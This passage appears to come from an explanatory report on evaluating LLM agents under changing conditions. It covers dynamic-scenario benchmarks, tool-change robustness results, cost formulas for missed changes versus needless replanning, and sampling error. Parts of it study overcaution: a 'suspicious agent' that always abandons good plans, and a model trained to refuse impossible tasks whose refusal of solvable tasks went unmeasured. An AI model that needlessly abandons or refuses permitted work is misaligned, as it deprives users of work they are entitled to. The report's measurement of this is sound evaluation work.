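| Whole task, dynamic version | 8.8 | 12.0 |
| Recognize the relevant changing elements | 90.0 | 81.2 |
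| State the rule by which the fire spreads | 21.0 | 11.8 |
| Predict the fire over three rounds | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| Plan a safe route from correct predictions | 13.4 | 14.3 |

Zhu and colleagues report that performance fell by more than 50% in dynamic scenarios. For two of the eight models, it fell by more than 80%. The other six solved at most 1.3% of the static scenarios, so their results provide almost no evidence about the effect of change.

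The scores for the separate stages suggest that the models had more trouble planning than noticing change. GPT-4 recognized most of the elements that mattered, but even with correct predictions it found a safe route only 13.4% of the time. A moving fire is harder to plan around than a wall, even for a planner that knows exactly how the fire will move. The models also could not look at the room again on the way, as a real agent usually could. The drop is therefore good evidence that these 2024 models planned poorly around moving hazards, but weak evidence about how agents react to unexpected information.

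Singh and colleagues used a language model to label how far each run progressed. GPT-5.5 recognized the altered condition in 80.6% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47.1% for Grok. The labeling model was based on GPT-5.5, so it may have followed that model's reasoning more easily. Still, the difference in strategy revision is large, and Grok also completed far fewer altered tasks.

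None of these studies counts the time a model takes to generate its output. To find out whether an agent acts too late, evaluators need to compare its scores with and without that time counted, as Gaia2 does.

### Different kinds of change

Even a well-controlled result may not apply to other kinds of change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places using 12 tools for coordinates, phone numbers, ticket prices and similar facts. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example runs, and the other with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers in the right format. The names and phone numbers were random strings, so the models had to use the tools instead of answering from memory.

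Lv and colleagues then tested both versions on 880 new questions, first with the familiar tools and then with one kind of change at a time. The table shows accuracy at the end of training. The figures for the unchanged test were calculated from the published ratios.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Different keyword in the format for calls | 81.6% | 92.4% |
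| Tools return plain text, not structured data | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Vague or colloquial question | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Irrelevant details in the question | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Price tool now does another job under its old name | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Price tool returns an error | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Price tool returns nothing | 45.8% | 50.0% |

When the price tool returned an error or nothing, another tool could supply the answer. When the price tool's function changed, its description reflected the change and a new tool took over the old function. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning often still called the tool with the familiar name. Lv and colleagues infer that this model had memorized tool names, while the other model relied more on descriptions.

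The paper's plain-language summary states that models trained with reinforcement learning adapt better. That fits most of the tool changes in the table but not the changes to the question, where irrelevant details lowered the reinforcement-trained model's score by 30 points and the other model's by only 7. A company whose customers write long, rambling requests might be better off with the model that is worse at handling changes to tools. So a single robustness score depends on which changes the designers include and how many tasks contain each.

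The experiment covers one small model and one training run per method. The tools differ between training and testing but mostly stay the same during a task, so the experiment tests whether training carries over to new conditions. It provides little evidence about how the agent handles events that happen while it works.

Designers can defend artificial changes on the grounds that researchers can control them, but so far there is only modest evidence that the skills they test carry over to real changes. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of original and altered tasks, and it succeeded on 29.5% of new altered tasks from the same source, compared with 11.1% when trained on unaltered tasks alone. On altered tasks from another terminal benchmark, the figures were 5.0% and 2.7%. They also had a language model judge how plausible each alteration was in real software, which helps to exclude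 absurd cases but doesn't show how often the others happen.

### False alarms and the frequency of change

If every task in a benchmark contains a damaging change, an agent that always assumes one has occurred loses no points. In real use, that agent would keep abandoning good plans. A benchmark can detect this habit only if it also includes tasks in which nothing relevant changes.

Suppose evaluators run two agents on 100 booking tasks with a damaging change and 100 without one. One agent, the suspicious agent, always discards its plan and starts again before paying. The other, the selective agent, does so only if it finds signs of a change.

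| | Suspicious agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed changes, out of 100 changed tasks | 0 | 20 |
| Needless replanning, out of 100 unchanged tasks | 100 | 10 |

On the changed tasks alone, the suspicious agent looks perfect. Which agent is better in use depends on how often changes occur and what each mistake costs. If p is the share of tasks with a damaging change, the average cost of mistakes per task is

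cost = p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × c

where m is the share of changes the agent misses, L is the loss from missing one, f is the share of unchanged tasks in which it replans needlessly, and c is the cost of doing so.

Suppose the penalty for a missed change is ten times the penalty for a needless replan, so that L = 10 and c = 1. If 1% of tasks contain a change, the total penalty over 1,000 tasks is 990 for the suspicious agent and 119 for the selective agent. The suspicious agent has the lower total only if more than about 31% of tasks contain a change. When changes are rare, most of the selective agent's replans are needless too. In those 1,000 tasks it replans 107 times, and only 8 of these replans are necessary.

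Rereading a fare usually takes much less work than starting again, so an agent can check far more often than it replans. A benchmark should count checks and replans separately. False alarms can also lower an agent's score, as they did with the screen watcher PUSV.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) reports the number of replans alongside the reward. Its method interrupts an agent's plan when a partner's behaviour contradicts what the agent believes about that partner. Simpler rules, such as replanning every ten steps, could achieve similar rewards only by replanning far more often, so the rewards alone would not have shown most of the difference.

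Measures of refusal can have the same gap, as with STT-Arena's impossible tasks. Lv and colleagues also calculate their refusal rate only on impossible tasks. By adding disrupted examples to the training data, they raised their supervised model's refusal rate after a fatal error from 0.2% to 99.6%. The new model apparently didn't refuse indiscriminately, because on three difficult tests with solvable tasks it kept at least 90% of the accuracy its predecessor had under normal conditions. The share of solvable tasks it refused would have been a more direct measure of indiscriminate refusal.

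Kadu and colleagues include runs where an unrelated record changes or nothing changes. These are the right controls for false alarms, but judging by the number of runs, each experiment has only three or four. They can reveal a broken system, but there are too few to estimate how often an agent overreacts.

Designers have a good reason to include more changes than an agent would meet in use. If only 1% of tasks contained a change, a benchmark of 227 tasks would have only about two such tasks. Evaluators can correct for the higher frequency if they know the success rates with and without changes. The figures from Singh and colleagues imply that GPT-5.4-mini would complete more tasks overall than Kimi 2.6 if fewer than about 12% of tasks contained a change, and fewer if the share were higher. The benchmark doesn't measure that share, so a company would have to estimate it from its own records,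 for instance by counting how often a fare changed between search and payment.

### Sampling error

A score is also uncertain because a benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The best model on STT-Arena passed about 35% of 227 tasks. The standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 227), or about 3.2 percentage points, so a rough 95% confidence interval is 29% to 41%.

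Hui and colleagues report the standard deviation across each model's three runs. A small standard deviation shows that the model gets nearly the same total each time, but all three runs use the same 227 tasks. If a model always passes the same 79 tasks and always fails the other 148, it scores about 35% in every run and the standard deviation is zero. A different set of 227 tasks could easily have given 32% or 38%, and more runs on the same tasks can't reduce that error.

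Repeating runs helps if luck plays a large role within each task. If the model had the same 35% chance of passing every task, averaging three runs would cut the error from 3.2 points to 1.8, but scores from single runs would typically vary by about 3.2 points. If they vary by only 1 point, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and averaging three runs lowers the error only to 3.1 points.

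Even 3.2 points may be too low, because the formula treats the tasks as independent. If one language model writes many of the tasks from the same few patterns, 227 tasks provide less information than 227 unrelated ones would. The calculation also accounts only for the number of tasks, not for whether they resemble real work.

The scores in the grid game are even less certain. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points for 50 games and about 22 points for five. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call the model rankings unstable, but chance alone could explain many of the reversals among the four stronger models. On the largest grid, the best and worst of those four are 12 points apart, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference.

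Comparing two conditions on the same tasks can be more precise, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Kadu and colleagues count only the tasks on which the two conditions gave different results. In the clinic experiment, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 13 tasks when it saw the new location but failed them when it saw the reminder. No task had the opposite result. If both conditions were equally good, the probability of a split at least this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. A large, consistent effect can therefore be convincing with just 16 tasks. For Sonnet 5's insurance claims, the split was 8 to 0, with a probability of about 0.008, which was no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for the paper's 12 tests.

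### The case for static benchmarks

When changes are rare, an agent's score on tasks without them is the best single guide to how many tasks it will complete. On average, the models that Singh and colleagues tested completed 84.1% of the original tasks in the table's set and 53.4% of the altered ones. If 2% of tasks in actual use contained such an alteration, the overall rate would be 83.5%. Halving the gap between the two rates would add 0.3 points, less than a 1-point improvement on ordinary tasks would add. This calculation treats all failures as equal, so it doesn't apply where acting on outdated information could do serious harm.

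Static benchmarks are also easier to repeat, and their failures are easier to diagnose because an analyst doesn't have to work out what the fares were at each moment or whether an event happened on time.

A static score can't show how an agent will respond to change, and GPT-5.4-mini's fall below Kimi 2.6 is a reason not to rely on static scores alone. But readers need a static score to interpret a dynamic one. If an agent completes 35% of disrupted tasks, the disruptions may have reduced its completion rate on those tasks slightly, from 40%, or by more than half, from 90%.

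Running each task in both versions doubles the number of runs, unless the designer uses fewer tasks. With a budget of 227 runs, an evaluator could test 113 tasks in both versions. The sampling error of a 35% score on the changed tasks would rise from 3.2 to about 4.5 percentage points, but the evaluator would have a baseline for interpreting that score.
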